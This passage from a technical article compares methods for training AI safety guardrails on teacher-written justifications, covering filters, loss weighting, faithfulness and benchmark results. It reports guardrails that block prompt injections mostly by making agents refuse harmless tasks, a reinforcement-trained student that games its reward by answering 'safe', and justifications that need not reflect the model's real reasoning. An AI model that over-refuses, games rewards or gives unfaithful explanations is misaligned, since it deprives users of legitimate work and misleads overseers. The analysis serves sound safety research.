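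If GPT-5.4 tends to refuse whole tasks that contain an injected instruction, the filter will remove mostly "update" records, which Tri-Guard needs most.

The surviving records do not count equally in training. Each gets a confidence score, the average log probability that the teacher assigned to the words it wrote:

c = (1/n) Σ log p(token),

where n is the number of tokens in the teacher's answer. (Another passage in the paper describes the score as the mean probability itself, over the feedback alone.) The researchers rescale c into a weight between a fixed minimum and maximum, so that records with higher scores influence the student more.

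This score measures how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the reasoning is right. Suppose the teacher writes "This request involves illegal activity" with a typical token probability of 0.95, and the specific sentence about the neighbour's absence with a typical probability of 0.80. The scores are −0.05 and −0.22, so the stock phrase gets the larger weight. Uncertain wording may also be more common in close cases, so the weights would favour the same examples as the filter.

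Tri-Guard nevertheless performed well. The table averages results over four agents and two kinds of injection attack, one placed in the user's request and one in a tool's output.

| Guardrail | Attack succeeded | Original task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| Untrained base model | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| Tri-Guard | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

The untrained base model, Qwen3.5-9B, blocked more attacks than Tri-Guard, but mostly by making the agent abandon the task. Training taught the guardrail to keep the agent working on the harmless part of a task, but the trained guardrail let a few more attacks through. Tri-Guard was also slightly more lenient on openly harmful tasks, with a harm score of 13.1, compared with 9.9 for the base model and 47.8 without a guardrail.

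It is unclear how much of this is due to the teacher's explanations. The training records also contained the gold decisions, and the paper has no comparison with a version trained on decisions alone or with versions without the filter or the weights.

### Asking why the prompt is safe and why it is unsafe

Islam and Surdeanu also use the gold label as a test, but they make the test harder. Language models tend to accept the assumption in a question, so a model asked "why is this unsafe?" will often find something unsafe. LEG's annotation procedure uses this confirmation bias as a check.

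GPT-4o-mini receives each prompt twice, once with a request to explain why it is considered safe and which words suggest so, and once with the same request about "unsafe". One of the two requests always contains a false premise. GPT-4o-mini can reject either premise because the answer format has separate fields for its own verdict, safe keywords, unsafe keywords and a very short justification. The procedure discards the evidence unless both verdicts match the gold label, then keeps the words that appear in both answers.

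Islam and Surdeanu give the example "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data". When asked why this was safe, GPT-4o-mini replied that it was unsafe and listed "hack into" and "steal personal data". When asked why it was unsafe, it listed "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". Islam and Surdeanu used the overlap, "hack" and "steal personal data", as the evidence.

The wifi prompt might well fail this test. When GPT-4o-mini is told that the prompt is safe, it could accept that the user is probably a house-sitter, and the record would then have no evidence phrases. The record would keep its gold label, though, so the student could still learn from the verdict. Tri-Guard's filter is stricter because it discards the whole record.

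The procedure produced evidence for 65.7% of the items in Aegis 2.0, 66.7% in WildGuardMix and 85.8% in ToxicChat. The share may be higher in ToxicChat because many of its prompts are harmless and unambiguous.

Islam and Surdeanu tested whether the gaps matter by removing more evidence. When trained with evidence for only 20% of Aegis 2.0, LEG reached a word-level F1 of 73.9, compared with 76.6 with all the available evidence. On ToxicChat, the corresponding scores were 54.4 and 59.9. They conclude that partial coverage does little harm. However, they removed evidence at random from prompts that had already passed the two-question test, and the reference words in the test sets came from the same procedure. The experiment therefore shows that LEG needs evidence for fairly few of the prompts that pass the test. It doesn't test how well LEG finds evidence in the prompts that failed, which are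 probably the ambiguous ones.

They also compared the evidence with human judgement by having one expert mark the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each of the three test sets. The expert's agreement with GPT-4o-mini was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 on Aegis 2.0, 0.55 on WildGuardMix and 0.44 on ToxicChat. Most disagreements were about where a phrase should end. For example, GPT-4o-mini tended to mark "kill" where the expert marked "kill someone".

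Islam and Surdeanu treat this as a minor difference because both usually contain the core word. It may be more serious for a guardrail, because a student that learns to mark only "kill" does little to help a reviewer distinguish a request about killing a person from the process prompt.

The expert's markings were also used to compare LEG's procedure with a common alternative, a jury of models. Three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, marked unsafe words, and a word counted only if all three marked it. The table gives word-level F1 against the expert's markings.

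| Source of the marked words | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG (large), trained on the jury's words | 52.1 | 40.6 | 26.7 |
| LEG (large), trained on the two-question words | 66.1 | 58.4 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked directly | 53.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |

The two-question method clearly beat this jury. Part of its advantage may come from the choice of teacher, since GPT-4o-mini was not on the jury. The jury's unanimity rule also leaves few words to learn from. More surprisingly, the student matched the expert better than GPT-4o-mini did on two of the three datasets, so a student need not be worse than its teacher at finding evidence. With only one expert and 50 prompts per dataset, the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

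### Letting the base model argue both sides

Islam and colleagues object to the first method because the teacher explores only the interpretation that the gold label favours. They include arguments for both interpretations in ARBITER's training records. They also don't need a large teacher, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that later becomes the guardrail, writes the reasoning.

The teacher model writes its justification in three short pieces without seeing the gold label. It separately writes the best case that the prompt is safe and the best case that it is unsafe, each in at most 24 tokens. It then reads both cases in random order and writes a comparison of up to 40 tokens, choosing the better-supported one.

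For the wifi prompt, the safe case might be that a house-sitter has lost the password, and the unsafe case that the user wants to use the network without the owner knowing. The comparison might favor "safe" because the prompt shows no sign of secrecy. The developers then add a line naming the winner, which they set to match the gold label, here "unsafe". The stored record would therefore contain a comparison favoring "safe", followed by "unsafe" as both the winner and the final label.

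Islam and colleagues describe no filter for removing such records. Instead, part of the training loss pushes the model's internal representation of the comparison towards the side that the gold label supports. This may reduce contradictions in the trained guardrail's output, but some remain. Two annotators examined ARBITER's output on 200 test prompts from Aegis 2.0, and in about 30 cases the comparison supported one label while the guardrail returned the other. The comparison matched the gold label in about 80% of cases. In about 15%, at least one of the three pieces didn't serve its purpose, for instance because the "unsafe" case contained no argument that the prompt was unsafe. The annotators agreed closely (a kappa between 0.83 and 0.92). However, they judged the trained guardrail's output, and nobody reports how often the original training records were contradictory.

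Another problem with having the student write its own justifications is that only the gold label can correct gaps in its knowledge. Suppose a prompt uses a slang drug name that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has never learned. The model's argument that the prompt is unsafe will be weak, its comparison will favour "safe", and the gold label will contradict both without explaining the slang. A larger teacher could have supplied its meaning.

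ARBITER also depends partly on a larger teacher, because the evidence phrases in its final answers come from LEG's annotations, which GPT-4o-mini wrote. Any gaps and patterns in those annotations, such as the frequent use of "kill" over "kill someone", presumably carry over to ARBITER.

### How the teacher's policy gets into the data

Islam and colleagues warn that a large teacher may pass on its biases, but they don't measure this. Such biases would be easy to miss because every filter described so far compares only labels, so a biased justification with the right label passes all of them.

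Some of the bias comes from the instructions. ARBITER's instructions define an unsafe prompt as one that requests or encourages "harmful, illegal, abusive, or dangerous actions", and they list sexual content as something that can support an unsafe reading. An operator that allows its chatbot to write romantic fiction has a different policy. The instructions also don't specify which country's laws determine what is "illegal". If the teacher writes that using a neighbour's wifi is a crime, the student learns a legal claim that may be false where the operator does business, though the label "unsafe" might still fit the operator's policy.

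When the instructions don't cover a case, the teacher relies on what it learned in training. In one output that Wen and colleagues print, GPT-4o classifies a question about buying a slave under "Child Abuse", on the grounds that trafficking often involves children. It also adds "Human Trafficking", which is not one of BeaverTails' categories. The item is plainly unsafe, and GPT-4o labels it correctly, but the categories reflect GPT-4o's associations more than the dataset's policy.

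Mixing datasets adds to the difficulty. GuardReasoner's seed data come from four sources whose annotators followed different guidelines, so similar prompts can have different gold labels. If the teacher must explain every label and its instructions don't state which policy applied, its justifications may contradict one another. The student would then learn two incompatible rules about borrowing wifi, each supported by a fluent justification.

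A teacher that refuses to write justifications could also leave a dataset short of the most harmful material. When Liu and colleagues tested general-purpose models as guardrails, GPT-4o declined to process 36.8% of the requests on average, apparently because the material to be classified was itself harmful. They counted those refusals as "harmful" verdicts. Refusals don't seem to have removed much of GuardReasoner's own training data, since three of its four sources lost no records.

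A developer can check for some of these biases by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the neighbour's sex or nationality, and seeing whether the teacher's reason changes. The developer can also have a second teacher from a different company justify the same examples, then read the pairs that differ. Agreement between the two teachers doesn't rule out a shared bias, because models trained on similar text can make the same assumption.

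### What a spot check should look for

Automatic filters don't check most of the wording, so annotators have to read a sample of the explanations. Unlike GuardReasoner's annotators, they should read the prompt and the policy and choose their own label before seeing the model's explanation.

Each of the following faulty records for the wifi prompt has a label that matches the gold label, so a label filter would accept it.

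| Faulty content | What the annotator should notice |
|---|---|
| "The user admits that she never gave permission." | The prompt is silent about permission, so the teacher has invented a fact. |
| "Access to a network can lead to stalking and identity theft." | The harm is speculative, like the violence in the fare-dodging example. |
| "The user may be a house-sitter who lost the password." | The reason supports the opposite label. |
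| Evidence phrase: "How do I get onto" | The phrase is just as common in harmless prompts. |
| Category: privacy | The category is on the list, but another may fit the policy's definition better. |

The invented admission is probably the easiest to overlook, because it differs from the acceptable sentence, "with no sign that she agreed", by only a few words and sounds more convincing.

A clean result establishes less when the sample is small. If an annotator finds no errors in n randomly chosen records, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. One GuardAdvisor annotator accepted all 128 sampled records, which is consistent with an error rate of up to 2.3%, or nearly 4,900 of the 208,000 records. A random sample can also miss errors concentrated in a small category. If 1% of the records concern unauthorised access, a sample of 128 will contain about one of them. Sampling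 a fixed number of records from each category and each label avoids this.

The discarded records also need checking. For Tri-Guard's method, these are the cases where the teacher disagreed with the gold label, and for LEG's, the prompts left without evidence. If annotators mostly side with the teacher, the dataset has a labelling problem. If they mostly side with the gold label, the filter is removing cases that are difficult for the teacher, and the developer could have people write those justifications by hand. If they split, as they might over the wifi prompt, the developer could note in the record that the answer depends on permission, which is more useful to a reviewer than a confident argument for either side.

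## Training the student to give a label, a category and a justification

A stored record specifies the label, category and justification the student should write. The developer still has to choose their order and how much each counts in training.

### Which part comes first

Most guardrails write one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so the order of the label, category and justification matters because each can influence only the parts that come after it.

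| Guardrail | Output, in order |
|---|---|
| ThinkGuard | label, harm categories, justification |
| GuardReasoner | step-by-step reasoning, labels |
| ARBITER | the cases for "safe" and "unsafe", comparison, winner, label, evidence phrases |
| LEG | label and marked words at the same time |

Let x be the input, y the label, k the harm category and e the justification. ThinkGuard is label-first, and Wen and colleagues model its output as

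P(y, k, e | x) = P(y | x) · P(k | x, y) · P(e | x, y, k).

GuardReasoner is reason-first and has no fixed list of categories. Liu and colleagues train it to model

P(e, y | x) = P(e | x) · P(y | x, e).

In ThinkGuard the label depends only on the input, and the justification then has to fit the label, whereas in GuardReasoner the label can also depend on the reasoning.

Wen and colleagues format ThinkGuard's training data as a two-round conversation. The guardrail gives its verdict in the first round and its reasoning in the second, so an operator who only needs the verdict can skip the second. They report that this performs about as well as ordinary training on step-by-step reasoning. GuardReasoner, by contrast, has to finish its reasoning before it can return a label. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) studied a compromise, a dual-mode guardrail that can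 run with or without reasoning. They found that dual-mode training and shorter reasoning can both save time while maintaining performance.

The order also affects the score that an operator compares with a threshold. A label-first guardrail gives P(unsafe | x) directly, as the probability of one token, whereas a reason-first guardrail gives the probability of "unsafe" after the reasoning it wrote in that run. Suppose that on the wifi prompt a reason-first guardrail writes about the missing permission in 60% of runs and then gives "unsafe" a probability of 95%. In the other 40% it writes about a house-sitter and gives "unsafe" 10%. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61%, but any single run gives either 95% or 10%. The operator would have to average many runs to estimate the 61%.

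In label-first training, the justification always follows the gold label, so the student learns to justify whatever label comes first. In use, that label is the student's own and may be wrong. If ThinkGuard labelled the wifi prompt "safe", its training would favour a fluent sentence about a house-sitter, which would be consistent with the label but give a reviewer no hint of the mistake.

### ThinkGuard's loss

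Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the student's output is from the target. The usual loss for one token is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the student gave to the correct token. The loss is about 0.05 when p is 95% and 2.3 when p is 10%.

ThinkGuard's loss has two parts. In the notation used here, they are

L_label = −log P(y | x)

L_justification = −Σ_j log P(e_j | e_1, …, e_(j−1), x, y)

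L = L_label + L_justification,

where e_j is the j-th token of the justification. There is no separate term for the harm category, although ThinkGuard predicts one. The category tokens presumably belong to one of the two targets, but Wen and colleagues don't specify which.

In ThinkGuard's loss, the label contributes one term and a 100-token justification contributes 100, so the justification counts for more even though the formula seems to treat the two equally. Hsieh and colleagues' loss for copying reasons has a weight λ that could correct this imbalance, but ThinkGuard's has none. Code that averaged each part before adding them would also correct it, but the published formula includes no averaging.

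GuardReasoner has the same imbalance. Its first training stage minimises −log P(e, y | x), which treats reasoning and labels as one long text. The 8-billion-parameter version generates about 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for a version Liu and colleagues trained only on labels, so reasoning makes up roughly 93% of its output.

### Why an ordinary average neglects the verdict

Islam and colleagues designed ARBITER's loss to fix this problem. They divide the output into components, average the loss within each component, and then add the averages with a weight for each:

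L = 0.1 L_reasoning + 0.5 L_winner + 1.0 L_label + 1.0 L_evidence + 0.1 L_formatting + 0.2 L_alignment.

The winner is the intermediate verdict that ARBITER writes after comparing the two cases. Formatting means the brackets, commas and field names of the structured record. The calculation below excludes the alignment term, which works differently from the others.

For example, an output that uses ARBITER's full allowance of 88 reasoning tokens for the two cases and the comparison has 110 tokens in total if it also has one token for the winner, one for the label, six for evidence phrases and 14 for formatting.

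| Component | Tokens | Share under an ordinary average | Weight in ARBITER | Share under ARBITER's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 88 | 80.0% | 0.1 | 3.7% |
| Winner | 1 | 0.9% | 0.5 | 18.5% |
| Label | 1 | 0.9% | 1.0 | 37.0% |
| Evidence phrases | 6 | 5.5% | 1.0 | 37.0% |
| Formatting | 14 | 12.7% | 0.1 | 3.7% |

The label has 1/110 of the weight (about 0.9%) under an ordinary average, but 1/2.7 (about 37%) under ARBITER's loss, however long the reasoning is.

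These shares somewhat understate the label's effect on training. A token that the student already predicts with near certainty has a loss close to zero, so it hardly affects training, whatever its weight. The student soon learns to predict the brackets and field names, and it can already predict much of the reasoning because ARBITER's base model wrote it. A label that the student gets wrong keeps a high loss until the student learns to predict it correctly.

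The problem does appear in practice, however. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks the answers of medical AI systems. While training one of its specialist models to detect unsupported medical claims, the developers noticed that the model sometimes found the relevant evidence and explained it reasonably, then gave the wrong verdict. They added a term that compares the scores of the two possible verdicts,

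L_decision = −log [exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻))],

where s⁺ is the score of the correct verdict and s⁻ the score of the other. It acts only at the position of the verdict, so a long explanation cannot dilute it.

### How much component-wise averaging helps

Islam and colleagues compared the two ways of averaging on students that write a single line of reasoning and on students that argue both sides. They trained on each of three datasets and tested on all three, measuring F1 for the label and for the evidence words, which makes 18 comparisons for each type of student. Component-wise averaging scored higher in 17 of the 18 comparisons for each type. The table gives the label F1 when the training and test data came from the same dataset.

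| Reasoning | Averaging | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | ordinary | 83.6 | 87.4 | 52.6 |
| Single line | component-wise | 86.8 | 89.2 | 83.3 |
| Both sides | ordinary | 77.8 | 84.0 | 70.8 |
| Both sides | component-wise | 87.1 | 88.9 | 82.2 |

The gains are largest on ToxicChat. Toxic prompts are rare there, so the student has few examples of unsafe verdicts to learn from, and diluting them may do more harm.

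When the loss was averaged in the ordinary way, students that wrote reasoning did worse on all three datasets than a student that wrote only the label and evidence phrases. This supports the idea that long reasoning crowds out the label during training. But Islam and colleagues did not train the shorter student with component-wise averaging, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the reasoning helps apart from the change in loss.

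ARBITER's exact weights matter little. On the Aegis 2.0 development data, its weights gave an F1 of 87.9, and setting every weight to 1 gave 88.1. Changing one weight at a time produced scores between 87.0 and 88.7. Islam and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from averaging within each component rather than from careful tuning.

When Islam and colleagues cut the label's weight to 0.05 and left the rest at 1, the label's share of the loss fell to about 1.2%, close to its share under an ordinary average, but F1 was still 88.2. The student had probably already learned the verdict from the winner, which ARBITER writes first and which the final label matches in 99.5% of cases. Reducing the winner's weight gave the lowest score in the test, though the drop was only about one point. At least one verdict token seems to need a substantial weight, but which one seems to matter less. Islam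 and colleagues don't report a run with low weights on both.

### One encoder with two outputs

LEG avoids the problem of long text because it generates none. Islam and Surdeanu built it on DeBERTa-v3, an encoder that processes the whole prompt at once and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) reflecting the token and its context. Its three versions have 22, 86 and 304 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for ThinkGuard or ARBITER.

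Two small classifiers, called heads, read these vectors. The word head looks at each vector h_i separately and decides whether that token counts as unsafe. The prompt head needs a single vector for the whole prompt, so LEG first computes a weighted average,

v = Σ_i α_i h_i,

where the weights α_i are learned and add up to 1. The prompt head then turns v into a label. Neither head sees the other's output, so the label cannot depend on the marked words and the marked words cannot depend on the label.

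The joint loss combines the two tasks:

L = L_prompt / (2σ₁²) + L_words / (2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂.

The student learns σ₁ and σ₂ along with its other parameters. A larger σ gives its task less weight, and the log terms keep the student from reducing the loss by increasing σ indefinitely. For a fixed task loss, the total loss is lowest when σ² = L_task, which gives that task a weight of 1/(2 L_task). If the prompt loss is 0.1 and the word loss is 0.4, the weights settle near 5 and 1.25, and each weighted loss is about 0.5. LEG therefore balances the label and evidence losses automatically, whereas ARBITER uses hand-chosen weights. When a prompt has no evidence annotations, LEG's developers set its word loss to zero.

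Sharing an encoder mostly helped LEG mark the right words. Islam and Surdeanu compared LEG's largest version with a model of the same size that they trained only to mark words. LEG had the higher word-level F1 on Aegis 2.0 (79.6 against 69.5), WildGuardMix (75.8 against 70.4) and ToxicChat (66.0 against 45.5). The advantage did not always carry over to a dataset the model wasn't trained on. After training on ToxicChat, LEG scored 38.1 on WildGuardMix, while the model that only marks words scored 47.9.

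### Extra weight for typically unsafe words

LEG's loss also uses word counts from the training data. For each token, the developers count how often it has the label "safe" and how often "unsafe", and compute

δ = |c_safe − c_unsafe| / (c_safe + c_unsafe).

They set δ to zero if the token's label in the current prompt goes against its usual one. The loss for that token is then

[1 + δ (1 − p)^γ] · (−log p),

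where p is the probability the student gave to the correct label and γ controls how fast the extra penalty fades as p rises. The prompt head's loss has the same form.

If "kill" is labeled unsafe in 90 of its 100 appearances, δ is 0.8. When the student gives the correct label for "How to kill someone?" a probability of only 30%, its loss with γ = 2 is 39% higher than ordinary cross-entropy. The prompt about killing a process is safe, which is the opposite of the usual label for "kill", so δ is zero and the student gets the ordinary loss.

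This extra penalty could encourage shortcuts. If "wifi" appears mostly inside evidence phrases for break-in requests, the penalty increases the loss whenever the student fails to mark it, but adds nothing when "wifi" is harmless. Islam and Surdeanu reply that the student can learn the exceptions because it still has to predict the correct label from vectors that reflect context. However, only the ordinary part of the loss trains the student on those exceptions.

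The evidence for the extra penalty is mixed. Islam and Surdeanu compared training with and without it in 36 settings, covering two model sizes, three training sets, three test sets and both heads (label and evidence words). Results were better with the penalty in 22 settings. If the penalty had no effect and the settings were independent, a result of 22 or more would occur by chance about one time in eight. Results were better with the penalty in 17 of the 24 settings where the training and test data came from different datasets, but in only 5 of the 12 where they came from the same one. The benefit was also confined to the label, where results were better with the penalty in 13 of 18 settings, compared with 9 of 18 for the evidence words.

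### Learning from the student's own mistakes

The training described so far uses finished records. A second stage can instead use the student's own outputs, which show where it still makes mistakes.

GuardReasoner's second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better output in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Liu and colleagues build the pairs in four steps.

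1. They have the student answer each training example several times, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
2. They keep the examples that received both correct and incorrect answers, and call these hard samples.
3. They train three more students on different parts of the data and add the hard samples that those students find.
4. For each hard sample, they pick one correct answer and one incorrect answer at random.

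This produced about 15,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter version. The loss for one pair is

L = −w · log σ(A − B),

where σ here is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A measures how much more likely the correct answer has become compared with a frozen copy of the student, and B measures the same for the incorrect answer. The loss falls as A rises above B. The weight w runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for examples that the student usually gets wrong. Liu and colleagues also keep the first stage's loss in the mix, with a weight of 2, because training could otherwise make the model collapse.

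The second stage raised average F1 modestly, from 81.0 to 82.0 for the 1-billion-parameter version, from 81.9 to 82.6 for the 3-billion version and from 83.3 to 84.0 for the 8-billion version. The smallest version's score for judging prompts fell from 78.6 to 77.2, but its scores for replies and refusals rose. The second stage used fairly little compute, taking 5.3 GPU-hours for the largest version, compared with 25.2 for the first stage.

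"Correct" here refers only to the labels. Suppose GuardReasoner answers the wifi prompt four times. Two answers say "safe", a third says "unsafe" because the owner is away and hasn't agreed, and a fourth says "unsafe" because questions about wifi usually come from hackers. The third and fourth are equally eligible as the preferred answer, and if the fourth is picked at random, training makes its bad reason more likely.

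Wrong gold labels cause a related problem. When the student usually gives the correct label for a mislabeled example, the method counts most of the student's answers as mistakes and gives the example a high weight. It then trains the student to prefer the wrong label and the reasoning that led to it.

### Teachers that grade the student's own words

The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* describes a finer-grained way to learn from the student's own output. LingSante MedGuard reads a medical AI's response and the patient's context, then returns a verdict and a reason. One of its seven teachers judges overall risk, and the other six specialise in tasks such as applying medical rules, checking calculations and locating the sentence that contains an error. Each training example goes to the teacher responsible for its task.

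In the first stage, the student learns to continue answers that the teachers wrote. But in use it has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in its training data.

The second stage, on-policy distillation, addresses this. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The feedback for a token u is

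A = log q(u) − log π(u),

where q is the teacher's probability and π the student's. A positive A makes the token more likely in future, and a negative A makes it less likely.

On the wifi prompt, the method could penalize the student for inventing a fact. Suppose the student writes "The user admits that she never gave permission", and gives "admits" a probability of 50% after "The user". If the teacher would have given it only 5%, A is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to write it. GuardReasoner's second stage, like a label filter, would have accepted the sentence as long as the label was right.

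The developers measured F1 on 11 sets of medical risks. The last row shows the results when they replaced the second stage with reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for its answers instead of giving it a teacher's token-by-token feedback.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 81.7 | 81.8 | 84.7 |
| First stage, then on-policy distillation | 82.3 | 82.4 | 87.4 |
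| First stage, then reinforcement learning | 68.8 | 69.1 | not reported |

On-policy distillation helped at every size, but by only 0.6 points for the two smaller students. Reinforcement learning did much worse because the student increasingly answered "safe". GuardAdvisor's keyword reward failed in a similar way. A teacher's token-by-token feedback is probably harder to exploit than a single reward, because every part of the answer has to be likely under the teacher.

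The first stage of training still affects the result. In a separate test, the developers ran the same on-policy training on two versions of the smallest student. The version first trained on its own teachers' answers scored 82.3, while the version first trained on a mixture of sources scored 80.2.

These F1 scores cover the verdicts only. On-policy distillation also trains the reasons, but what it improves there is teacher agreement, not faithfulness.

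### What the losses leave out

None of these losses has a term that rewards the student when its justification describes its own computation. The losses train each part of the output to meet some other standard.

| Part of the training | What it compares the student's output with |
|---|---|
| Label terms | the gold label |
| Justification and evidence terms | text or words from the teacher or base model |
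| GuardReasoner's preference stage | the student's other answers, ranked by label |
| On-policy distillation | the teacher's probabilities |

This does not settle whether the student's justification is faithful. Two students could give identical probabilities for every output on every training example, even though one flags the wifi prompt because of the word "wifi" and the other because the owner is away. This can happen if the two cues always occur together in the training data. All the losses in the table depend only on the output probabilities, so both students get the same loss, and training does not favor the one whose justification is true.

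Reason-first order doesn't escape this argument. It lets the label depend on the reasoning, but no term checks that it does.

Some rewards encourage consistency between the verdict and the rest of the output. The LingSante MedGuard specialist that locates errors loses reward if it declares a text safe and also points to a faulty sentence. It gets credit for the location only when it correctly judges the text unsafe. This makes contradictions less likely, which helps anyone acting on the output. But a student that bases its verdict on the word "wifi" and consistently cites the owner's absence in its justification would still earn the full reward.

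#### ARBITER's alignment term

ARBITER's alignment term comes closer in one respect, because it uses the student's internal vectors as well as its output. It averages the vectors for the safe case, the unsafe case and the comparison. It then measures how similar the comparison is to each case, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. If s_safe and s_unsafe are the two similarities and s_gold is the one that matches the gold label, the main part of the term is

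−log [exp(s_gold) / (exp(s_safe) + exp(s_unsafe))].

For unsafe prompts, a second part pulls the comparison's vector towards that of the evidence phrases.

In the contradictory record for the wifi prompt, the comparison favours "safe" but the gold label is "unsafe". If the comparison has a similarity of 0.9 to the safe case and 0.7 to the unsafe case, the main part of the alignment term is 0.80. Swapping the similarities would reduce it to 0.60, a difference of only 0.04 after applying the weight of 0.2. The reasoning term still trains the student to reproduce the stored comparison word for word, including its conclusion that the prompt is safe. The two terms therefore conflict, and the alignment term can move the vectors without changing the text.

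More importantly, the target is the gold label, not the student's own decision. When the student is about to give the wrong label, the term pulls the comparison away from the view the student is acting on. This usefully encourages correct reasoning, but a faithful comparison would have to reflect the student's mistake.

Removing the alignment term lowered 13 of 18 F1 scores, so the term seems to help with labels and evidence words. Those scores don't measure whether the comparison matches the label, and Islam and colleagues checked for contradictions only in the full model, so the term's effect on contradictions is unknown.

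#### LEG's shared encoder

Both heads in LEG take the same vectors as input, so any signal in them that a word is unsafe is available to both. The improvement in word marking suggests that the two tasks draw on some of the same information.

LEG's prompt head and word head can use different parts of the same word vectors. Suppose each vector had only two numbers. "Wifi" is (4, 0), "neighbour's" is (0, 4) and every other word is (0, 0). The prompt head uses only the first number, and the word head uses only the second. On the wifi prompt, LEG would return "unsafe" because of "wifi" but mark "neighbour's" as the evidence. Both heads would have a low loss if the two words always appeared together in training and the annotations marked only "neighbour's". Given "How do I get onto my own wifi?", this LEG would return "unsafe" and mark no words.

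Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and the heads probably use many of the same ones, but the loss doesn't require this. The encoder also mixes information between words, so the vector for "wifi" may carry information about the neighbour. Even if both heads relied on that one vector, the marked word might not be the word that mattered.

#### What a faithfulness term would need

A loss that rewarded faithful evidence would have to test what the label depends on. During training, a program could delete "while she's away" from the wifi prompt, run the student again and give it a larger reward for choosing that phrase the more the probability of "unsafe" fell. Islam and Surdeanu test the finished LEG by hiding the marked words, and Islam and colleagues test ARBITER by deleting the evidence phrases, but neither guardrail's loss includes the result.

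Such a term would require at least one extra run for each phrase it tests. It would also be hard to extend to free text. For example, the most important part of the sentence about the wifi prompt is "with no sign that she agreed", but the prompt has no words about her agreement for a program to delete.

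## Checking the labels and categories, and whether justifications improve them

Training on justifications could improve the student's labels even if it doesn't make the justifications faithful. To test this, a developer can train two students from the same base model, on the same examples and with the same schedule. One learns to write the label "unsafe", the category "unauthorised access" and the sentence about the neighbour's network, while the other learns to write only the label and category. Any difference in their scores beyond chance then comes from training on the sentence.

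### Why an untuned baseline misleads

Wen and colleagues report that ThinkGuard, which they made by tuning Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, has an accuracy 16.1 points higher than the original Llama Guard 3. The fairer comparison is with a version they tuned on the same dataset with labels and categories but without the critiques.

| Test | Llama Guard 3 | Tuned on labels only | ThinkGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
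| BeaverTails, accuracy | 65.2 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| BeaverTails, F1 | 64.5 | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| ToxicChat, F1 | 43.4 | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set, F1 | 77.2 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| WildGuardMix, F1 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| Average F1 | 64.4 | 72.3 | 74.8 |

The critiques account for only 2.1 points of the gain in accuracy. The other 14 or so points come from tuning on BeaverTails, which taught the model the dataset's rules and categories. The categories matter because Wen and colleagues count an answer on an unsafe item as correct only if the category also matches.

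F1 probably understates the performance of the untuned model, Llama Guard 3. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds, was 87.9 on BeaverTails for Llama Guard 3, 91.0 for the label-only version and 91.2 for ThinkGuard. Llama Guard 3 therefore ranked the items almost as well as the tuned models, and much of the gap in F1 may have come from an unsuitable threshold.

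ThinkGuard had mixed results compared with the label-only version. It gained 7.5 points on ToxicChat and 4.9 on WildGuardMix, neither of which it had trained on, but lost 1.4 on BeaverTails. Its accuracy on BeaverTails rose while its F1 fell, which under the standard definitions means it correctly passed more safe items but caught fewer unsafe ones. Wen and colleagues give no error bars, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

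Wen and colleagues also trained a version that writes the explanation first. On BeaverTails, its accuracy was 78.1 and its F1 was 81.7, both lower than for the label-only version. ThinkGuard itself writes the label first, so any gain from the critiques came during training. This fits poorly with their description of ThinkGuard as a model that thinks slowly before it decides.

### New policies and small training sets

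*Safety Through Reasoning* separates the effect of training a guardrail on reasons from the effect of having it write them. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildGuardMix, with reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the gold labels. They trained one version in two modes, with the reasoning included in half the examples and only the labels in the other half. The table gives average F1 on standard safety tests and on custom policies, which are rules given to the guardrail only when it is in use.

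| Student | Standard tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels only | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Trained on full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Trained on one-sentence reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Trained in both modes, answers without reasoning | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Trained in both modes, answers with reasoning | 84.6 | 86.8 |

On the standard tests, the two-mode student did slightly better than the label-only student even when it wrote no reasoning, and writing the reasoning brought no further improvement. On custom policies, training in both modes added 1.0 point, and writing the reasoning added another 1.3. It seems plausible that a student needs to reason through a rule it has never seen, but not one it has been trained on with thousands of examples.

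Nearly all of the custom-policy gain came from one benchmark, CoSA, where full reasoning raised F1 from 81.8 to 88.2. On the other, DynaGuardrail, F1 rose only from 87.1 to 87.6. CoSA's policies can contradict what the student learned in training, for instance by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work.

The custom-policy result may not carry over to other models. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-4B, reasoning raised average F1 from 80.7 to 83.0 on the standard tests, but only from 83.1 to 83.4 on custom policies. These averages contradict their description of the trend as the same, with the clearest gains on custom policies.

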